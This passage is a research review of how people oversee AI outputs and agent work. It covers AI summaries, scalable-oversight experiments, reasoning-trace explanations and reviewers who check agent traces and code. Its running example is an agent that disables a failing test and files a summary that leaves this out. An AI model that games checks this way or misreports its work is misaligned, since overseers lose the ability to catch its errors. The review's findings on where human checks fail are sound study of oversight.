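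Some of this imbalance comes from the method. Someone who always ranks reviews first can never overrate an AI summary, and will underrate it whenever it changes her mind more than the reviews do. Most participants preferred the reviews, so the figures may reflect a general attitude to AI more than a failure to notice what influenced them in each case. Also, participants ranked helpfulness, and a person can know that a summary changed her mind and still find it unhelpful. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

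The study did not test anyone's understanding, so it is not evidence of overconfidence in the usual sense. It matters for oversight because an engineer might believe she approved a change because of the test results when the summary's positive description of them actually persuaded her.

AI summaries influenced participants much more when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. An overseer normally reads the summary first, when its influence is greatest, but these results suggest that reading the source afterward could still change her mind.

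Participants felt less well informed when the summary and the reviews conflicted. In that case, 81 per cent of answers indicated that they had all the information they needed, compared with 89 per cent when the two agreed. Gehlbach and colleagues likewise found that people were slightly more confident when they had read only one side.

### The studies side by side

The table compares the six main studies. "Gap" means the difference between judged and actual understanding.

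| Study | Sample | Real understanding | Felt understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 people in seven experiments | Shorter, less original advice than after web links; inferred from writing | Reported learning less | Not measurable, as both were lower |
| *Overconfidence without Understanding* | 102 students | Less accurate explanations than after the same texts without a chatbot | Largest drop after trying to explain | Overconfident, judging by their own later ratings |
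| Klopukh | 273 students | Same scores with AI guides as after rereading | Predictions rose after a plain guide or rereading, but not after a fill-in guide | +15 points with a plain guide, +11 after rereading, +6 with a fill-in guide |
| Etkin and colleagues | 195 people aged 18 to 22 | About 62% after a summary, 69% after the original | Ratings of the tools only | Not measured |
| Chan and colleagues | 50 people without medical training | Better with personalised AI summaries than with expert-written ones | Ratings of the summaries only | Not measured |
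| *First Impressions* | 278 people | Not tested | Underrated the summary's influence in about 28% of cases | Concerns influence, not understanding |

None of these studies had people read only an AI summary, predict their score on a test of the source, and then take that test. Etkin and colleagues tested people on the source but did not ask them to predict their scores, and Klopukh asked for predictions but let everyone read the source. The claim that AI summaries make readers overconfident about the source therefore rests on combining results from different experiments.

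The results fit together best if people judge their understanding by what they have just done, such as searching, rereading or trying to fill in a blank, and largely fail to adjust for what they have not seen. If so, a summary can cause overconfidence without raising anyone's confidence. If Etkin and colleagues' participants had predicted the same scores after reading the summary as after reading the original, their bias would have been about 6 points higher because they knew less. That increase is not enormous, and is roughly what Klopukh's students showed after rereading.

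But Melumad and Yun's participants lowered their estimates of what they had learned, which could partly or fully offset such an increase. Theirs is by far the largest body of evidence, and it counts against assuming that every summary reader is overconfident. The engineer may well sense that she knows less than if she had read all 400 steps, but the experiments give her no reason to think she can tell how much less.

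## Judging whether an AI's answer is right

An engineer who overrates her understanding of the agent's 400 steps might still be able to tell a sound repair from a bad one. If she could do this reliably, her overconfidence would matter much less. Experiments on scalable oversight usually test this ability. Participants see a question and an AI's answer, receive AI-written help, and decide whether the answer is right. They usually get more questions right than they would alone, but they also accept many of the AI's wrong answers.

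### Deference and illusory understanding

An overseer may accept a wrong answer out of deference, knowing that she can't check it herself but trusting the AI because it is usually right. She may also accept it because of illusory understanding, where she reads an explanation, feels that she has followed it, and wrongly believes that she has checked the answer. The engineer would be deferring if she approved the repair because the agent's last fifty repairs had worked. She would have illusory understanding if she approved it because she wrongly thought the summary had shown her how the repair works.

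People can defer without being overconfident. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and an overseer has no idea which. If she accepts all 100 answers and says she is 75 per cent sure of each, her calibration is perfect, but she has caught none of the 25 errors. A researcher who wants to know whether she is a useful check has to compare the share of right answers she accepts with the share of wrong answers she accepts. If the two shares are equal, she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, however well calibrated she is.

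Overconfidence can make people defer too little to AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people. Participants who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken.

An experiment can separate the two problems by showing some people only the AI's answer and others the answer with an explanation or summary. The first group has no explanation that could make them feel they understand, so if they accept wrong answers, they must be deferring to the AI or making their own mistakes. If the second group accepts more wrong answers, the increase is due to the explanation or summary.

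### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that laypeople would find hard. The model had already answered three of each person's four questions correctly and one incorrectly.

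Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then questioned the model freely, without using the internet, and stated their probabilities again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent. But the model's own accuracy on these questions was 75 per cent, so they would have done better by copying its answers. When the model was wrong, they chose the right answer only 72 times out of 192, or 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

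Participants did not defer completely, though. On average, someone who began at 50 per cent would have ended about 82 per cent sure of the model's original answer when it was right, and about 69 per cent sure when it was wrong. This difference arose partly because the model was inconsistent. In 20 of the 72 conversations that ended well despite the model's earlier mistake, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining what it told them, or both.

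Participants who read arguments for both answers were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, and were not detectably less accurate when it was right. Overall, they got 73 per cent of questions right, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned to analyse the model's errors separately, so the benefit when the model was wrong needs confirmation.

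The people who read both arguments were also slightly worse calibrated, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. An overseer whose main job is to catch errors might accept that drawback.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In the first experiment, people spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. The second gave them more time, access to the web and better pay. The participants were 106 freelancers who had done careful work on a trial task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840.

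For each question, they read an answer and its reasoning by gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web to check whether the answer was right. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which the same model had written.

The model was again right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

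Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Most of the claims in a long answer can be true even if its conclusion is false. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The model went through the two options phrase by phrase and noted that one used a word for crying and the other a word for screaming. A participant could look up both words, find that the model had translated them correctly, and become more confident in its conclusion. But looking up the words would not have revealed a mistake about grammar.

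The engineer could likewise become more confident by checking the claims in her summary, which are all true, but this wouldn't help her discover the disabled test.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The model learned largely from text on the web, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which web pages are misleading or hard to interpret. Someone who had never seen the model's answer might also have become more confident in the wrong answer. Over the whole task, participants' judgements also moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

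Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73 per cent, so the model's answers seem to have given the other participants no advantage. But the scores of these ten varied much more. Two of them got about 88 and 90 per cent, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two others got 50 and 58 per cent, less than almost everyone else. The model's answers may have pulled people towards its own score of 75 per cent, helping poor researchers and holding back good ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if the effect is real, it would be bad for a company that picks its reviewers for their expertise.

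### Which findings depend on the old models

The models in these experiments are now far behind the best available. In the second experiment, gpt-4-0613 wrote both the answers and the lists of points to research. Specialists judged that only about 40 per cent of the points would help a layperson, so the finding that the lists were useless may not apply to a newer model. In the first experiment, participants talked to an even older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, according to the paper's description of its method. (Its introduction names gpt-4-0613 instead.)

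Many of the successes in the first experiment also depended on the model contradicting itself. Errors would be harder to notice if a model was wrong but consistent, or was deliberately deceiving people. The finding that participants failed to beat the model is therefore more likely to hold for newer models than the finding that some participants caught its errors by questioning it.

The rise in confidence after research probably depends less on the model than on how people treat evidence, but its consequences would change with the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, people are usually right to become more confident in its answers, but the few remaining errors may be even harder to find.

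### Why an earlier experiment looked more successful

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with the same basic method of letting people question a model. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, then measure how well the participants do it with the model's help.

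One task used exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models' knowledge. The other asked about stories of about 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes, too little to read the whole story. Each task had 100 questions and five participants, but the results exclude one participant who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires people who need the model's help. On both tasks, people using the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36.

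Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have led to better answers. The researchers suggest that some of the success came from the simpler rule of answering if you know and otherwise deferring to the model.

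Someone who follows this rule can do better than either the model or a person alone without evaluating a single argument. Let k be the share of questions a person knows the answer to, and m the model's accuracy. If the model does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options. Alone, she would score about 55. If she instead used a model's answers for the other 60, and the model was right 70 per cent of the time, she would score 40 + 42 = 82, which is 12 points better than the model alone.

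Her advantage over the model is k × (1 − m), so it shrinks as the model improves. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, it is only two points. If the model already knows everything she knows, she has no advantage. The rule therefore gives little protection in the case scalable oversight has to address, where the AI knows more than its supervisor.

The length of the conversations doesn't prove that participants followed this rule. People probably ask more about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned the model. Length also didn't differ in the stories, where participants sent about 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers.

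The story task is closer to an overseer's job than the other task, because participants hadn't read the whole source and relied on the model to find what mattered in it. Prior knowledge would have helped little with an unfamiliar story, so their success is better evidence that people can get reliable information from an unreliable model, although this evidence comes from only four people.

Experiments on debate can also make an oversight method look better than it is. They often compare people who judge a debate with people who hear a single AI "consultant" told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time. In practice, a model normally argues for the answer it would give anyway, and someone who always agrees with it is right as often as the model. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human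 judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten this more realistic comparison.

### Overestimating scores on logic problems

People can also misjudge how well they did with an AI's help. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about this. In the study, 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right.

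Participants using AI solved an average of 13.0 problems, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI, but they thought they had solved 16.5. The improvement and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives them as three and four respectively. Participants were also only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, averaging 82 and 77 on a 100-point scale.

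Most of this overestimate was there before they had solved anything. At the start, participants expected to solve 16.0 problems with the AI's help, and working through all 20 raised their estimate by only half a point. They also overrated ChatGPT. They thought that it would have solved nearly 18 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7. (A few people gave impossible answers above 20, but the average was about the same in groups without such answers.)

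These figures suggest deference to the AI more than illusory understanding. About 59 per cent of participants said they relied heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. People who do that and believe the AI is nearly always right will think they have done well, even if they have no illusions about their grasp of logic. If they had used a newer model that solved 18 of the 20 problems, the same estimates could have been close to the truth.

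*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment by the same team. 452 people took the test, some with AI and others without, and the researchers promised a bonus to anyone who estimated their own score correctly. The AI users again scored higher than those without AI and again overestimated their scores, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the first result. But because everyone was offered the bonus, the experiment can't show whether people would have overestimated more without it.

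In the first experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in how much people overestimated. Neither how critically participants appraised AI nor how well they could use it was clearly related to overestimation. A company would have little reason to avoid reviewers who know a lot about AI, but it shouldn't assume that they judge their own work better.

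People who work with AI sometimes underestimate their test scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test. Those who had no AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had AI without special support underestimated theirs by 0.53. These AI users were a little more confident relative to their scores, but the differences between the study's five groups could easily be due to chance.

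### Reasoning traces, summaries and explanations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, and it is different from the record of an agent's actions. Companies often show users only a summary of the trace. A model can also write an explanation to justify its answer after giving it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these kinds of text. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and gave each person eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough science to read an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

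| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People judged AI answers most accurately when they read full reasoning traces or two-sided arguments, with 60.4 per cent of judgements correct. People who read a reasoning trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but just as many wrong ones. Those who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters more if a missed error would be serious, but they still accepted nearly half of them.

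According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only weakly for one-sided explanations and not at all for reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent among those who read a summary. Each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

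*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that also compared summaries with full reasoning traces. In it, 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in the earlier study, chosen so that the models got exactly five right. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

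| Shown to participants | Problems solved | Estimated score | Overestimate | Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 59% |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 59% |
| Full reasoning trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 56% |

None of the formats helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The last column gives the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The three figures did not differ significantly, and they are close to the 59 to 62 per cent that reading research suggests for how often people can tell which of two texts they understood better.

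Participants in all three groups solved more problems than the models had, so they weren't simply copying the models' answers. But those who read full reasoning traces solved the fewest. The format may not be the reason, because this group used gpt-oss-20b while the other two used GPT-5. The models had scored equally on these problems beforehand, but one may have written clearer text or given better replies to follow-up questions.

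Comparing the answer alone with the answer plus a summary is fairer, because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the AI and enjoyed using it more, but did not solve more problems. They took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for those who saw only answers, though they had some extra questions to answer about the summaries.

People who enjoyed using the AI more also overestimated their scores more. The researchers suggest that participants mistook a smooth and pleasant exchange for a sign of their own success, much as readers mistake ease of reading for understanding. But participants rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so some may have enjoyed the task because they thought they had done well.

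People who said they planned and checked their own thinking while using AI also overestimated slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18. A company will therefore learn little about how accurate its reviewers' judgement is by asking them how carefully they monitor it.

### How much the summary adds

In both experiments, most of the error was already present in people who saw no summary. People who saw only the answers overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems out of ten. Seeing a summary increased the overestimate by 0.22, which could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with an increase of up to about 0.6. In the smaller experiment, people who read a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Replacing the engineer's summary with only a message that the repair had worked would probably not help her judge the repair better.

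However, some evidence does suggest illusory understanding. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each summary had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants had accepted the answer 77 per cent of the time when they said yes, but only 25 per cent of the time when they said no. Their judgements were about equally accurate in both cases, at 57 and 58 per cent respectively, so feeling that they understood the reasoning didn't help them tell whether the answer was right. Participants rated the summaries after judging the answers, so some may have called a summary helpful because they had already decided that the answer was correct.

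Koch describes similar evidence from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But they may have trusted the AI more without thinking that they understood more themselves. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that measured people's confidence in their own judgements. That confidence rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it.

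Participants in these experiments could read the whole problem, and the summaries condensed a model's reasoning about it. But a summary of a completed agent task can leave out part of the problem itself. The engineer might have rejected the repair if she had known about step 212, whether or not she was inclined to defer to the agent. Neither experiment tested what happens when a summary omits a fact like that.

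## Reviewing an agent's work from an account of its steps

Someone reviewing an agent's finished task has to find out what the agent did, whereas someone judging an AI's answer to a logic problem has the whole problem in front of her. The reviewer usually relies on a trace, which is the record of the agent's steps that the software shows her. In small studies, reviewers working from traces missed many errors, and reorganising the trace made them more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In a study of programmers, such checks mostly failed before the reviewer had tested anything that could reveal the error.

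### What the reviewer sees

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The trace of the agent's work begins with a plan, a short list of what the agent intends to do. Below each item, each action, such as opening a page, has a line of text describing it, and the reviewer can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. Screenshots of the browser appear beside the text, and clicking on an action brings up the matching one. The trace ends with the agent's final answer and a summary of how it got there. The reviewer reads AI summaries here too, but unlike the engineer with her single page, she can click to see the details.

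Most of those details don't help a reviewer check the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 records of agents doing tasks on the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about three contained anything a reviewer would need. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. An agent's closing report is much shorter, but it leaves out most of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed thousands of coding sessions and found that the closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

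Reviewers could instead watch the agent as it works, but that uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

In the first Magentic-UI study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The results were still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed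 three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket had only two.

Participants knowingly accepted some of these errors. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". The failure rates therefore don't show how often people overlooked an error, which the next two studies measured more directly.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

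In the second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They could always open the full trace, and they also had one of three shorter accounts, which the researchers had made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a paragraph justifying the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

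| Account of the steps | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

(For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.)

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another said they could have followed a similar process themselves.

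The trouble with this reasoning is that a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. To compare aquarium passes with daily tickets, an agent should find both prices, multiply the daily price by the number of visits and subtract. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same plan. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the process looks reasonable in 95 per cent of runs that end in a right answer and 90 per cent of runs that end in a wrong one. A reviewer who began with no idea whether the answer was right should then conclude:

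chance the answer is right = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

She has learned almost nothing, though she may feel she has followed the work from start to finish. The flowchart was probably the most misleading account because it made the process most prominent and gave the least detail about each step.

Supporting evidence could reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots showed the information they would have looked for themselves. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed some of the information.

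Seeing an agent's process can also reveal an error when the agent has missed a step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote some reviews had children. This may explain why Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got much better results with a similar diagram. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks, either through an ordinary chat window alone or with a graph of the steps added. Participants recognised that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

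The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the results should have gone to three spreadsheets but the graph had only two branches, and all five people who saw it judged the task correctly. In another, the agent had treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as part of Europe. Nothing in the graph's structure looked odd, and only three of the six people with the graph caught the error, compared with two of six without it. Participants could open any step to see its inputs and outputs, so the graph gave them more than an outline. But every task in the study had gone wrong, so a graph that only made people more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

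Wu and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood what the agent had done, then tested them on it. With only the chat, participants rated their understanding at 3.88 out of 5 and answered 57 per cent of the questions about the process correctly. With the graph, the figures were 4.47 and 82 per cent. Participants' actual understanding rose along with their ratings, so a clearer account of an agent's steps doesn't have to make people overconfident. But participants with the graph still missed the failure in about a third of sessions, so they could know what the agent had done without realising that it was wrong.

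Participants who checked only the output judged the task correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the finished spreadsheet, judged it correctly in 17 of 23. One participant who had accepted a wrong result said it was like a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

### What 12 people can show about three designs

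The study can't support as clear a ranking of the three Magentic-UI accounts as their percentages suggest. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. If the flowchart and the list of requirements were equally good and every judgement were independent, a gap as large as the one between them would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

Each account also had its own set of tasks, and only two tasks in each set had wrong answers, so the list of requirements may have done best because its two errors were easier to find. Its users opened the original trace more often, eight times in total compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the list confusing because it was detached from the process, and one said they mainly had to check the whole trace themselves. Part of the list's advantage may therefore have come from users checking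 the trace.

### Faster and more confident, but about as accurate

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

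The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Confidence is measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
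| Time when the reviewer caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the reviewer caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when the reviewer missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

These figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which they rejected with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, participants were on average more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught.

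The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The freelancers who looked up Lojban words to check a model's translation made a similar mistake.

Catching the same number of errors in less time would still be useful to a company with thousands of runs to review, but the study doesn't show that the interface saves time or leaves accuracy unchanged. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Many participants also used the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces.

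Only the rise in confidence about missed errors has an interval that excludes zero, by just 0.01. That result is based on 22 missed errors, which the calculation treats as independent. All the judgements came from just 12 people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

A separate experiment makes the rise in confidence more believable. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people either an agent's answer with links to its sources or an interface that reopened the web pages the agent had relied on, with the evidence highlighted. Both versions included the trace. The new interface raised average confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one 68 per cent of the time with the new interface and 61 per cent without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions,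 not whether it had done them correctly. Part of the extra confidence may have been justified, since accuracy was slightly higher and the evidence was easier to inspect, but the study is too small to show how much.

### Where a check fails

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed programmers' checks of an agent's code from beginning to end. Each of the 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that caused no failed check or visible symptom. In two others, the code visibly failed, and in the remaining two it was correct. Participants had to run a set of tests before submitting their work, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

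The study examined agents' output in general and did not vary summaries. Participants had the code and a brief that listed every requirement. The study therefore can't show how much harm a summary does, but it shows how people can check an agent's work and still miss an error.

One task was to add up members' charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled those properly. But if someone entered a £50 charge and a £50 refund, the total would be £50 instead of zero.

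Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and usable results. The table shows how far they got in each check.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What went wrong in tasks that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required tests | 71 | 6 relied on these tests alone |
| Checked something else as well | 65 | 23 made only general checks, such as rerunning the example |
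| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 5 examined a different risk from the one that mattered |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not realise what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Resolved the defect | 28 | None |

Of the 28 resolved defects, 26 went through every stage. Participants fixed the other two without a check aimed at a particular risk, in at least one case by reading the code.

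Most of these failures came from checks that had little chance of finding the defect. Few came from a lack of checking, since participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 tasks. In 29 of the 43 unresolved tasks, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. Some asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write more tests, which can work only if the person knows what the new tests cover and omit.

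Experienced developers also make the mistake of relying on passing tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience. One shortcut they describe is treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct, because agent-written code is difficult to review. Most of the developers worked for the same company, so the practice may be more or less common elsewhere.

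The engineer could fail at any of these stages. If she reran the tests on the billing job, they would all pass, because the agent had switched off the one that failed. She could instead run the job for a customer with two accounts. If only one invoice came out, she would have evidence of a fault, but she might blame the test data. The summary she was given makes it especially hard to think of the right check, because it mentions neither disabled tests nor customers with two accounts. Participants in the experiment could at least go through a list of requirements and test each one.

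### When confidence ends the search

In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79 per cent), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that rechecked only work with a confidence rating of 3 or lower would have looked at nine of the 43.

Participants were almost as confident when the code was still defective as when they had repaired it. In the first of the study's two rounds, their confidence averaged 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. In the second, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22.

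Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They tested 86 programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. When an explanation did not match the assertion, the programmers were less accurate than with a good explanation, yet more confident than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99).

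The sequence of checks suggests that misplaced confidence can make people stop checking too soon. A participant who reruns the example, sees the expected result and feels sure has no reason to run a more relevant check. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it. Confidence might also lead participants to dismiss evidence they already have, which could explain some of the five tasks in which they misread it. Confidence is a poor explanation for the four tasks in which they recognised the defect but could not fix it.

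The difference in time doesn't prove that stopping early caused the misses, because people who found a defect then needed time to repair it. Time and success may also share a cause, such as a participant's interest in the task. Spending longer was not enough by itself. Participants caught 75 per cent of the billing defects in an average of 6.1 minutes, but only 8 per cent of the defects in a timetable task that took them 8.7 minutes. In the timetable task, the agent had merged classes that ran back to back, so a longer check would have helped only if it included two such classes.

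Some of the extra time probably went into thinking. On tasks where they resolved the defect, participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. These pauses could have come from reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, but also from waiting for the agent to reply.

Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents was not detectably related to success.

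Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They checked something beyond the required tests about as often in both rounds, in about 92 and 91 per cent of tasks, but they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of second-round tasks, up from 31 per cent. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks and had more practice. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so any drop in overconfidence came from better work rather than lower confidence.

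A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the contrast is more a reason for further research than an established effect.

### Felt thoroughness

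Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for the silent defects that participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they caught it, four gave equal ratings, and one gave a lower rating.

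The ratings were useful for comparing one person's work across tasks. When participants felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But people who always gave high ratings were not detectably more thorough than people who always gave low ones. A manager could therefore learn something when a reviewer who normally rates her thoroughness at 5 gives it a 3, but not from her colleague normally giving a 3. This fits the earlier finding that people who said they monitored their own thinking while using AI did not judge their scores more accurately.

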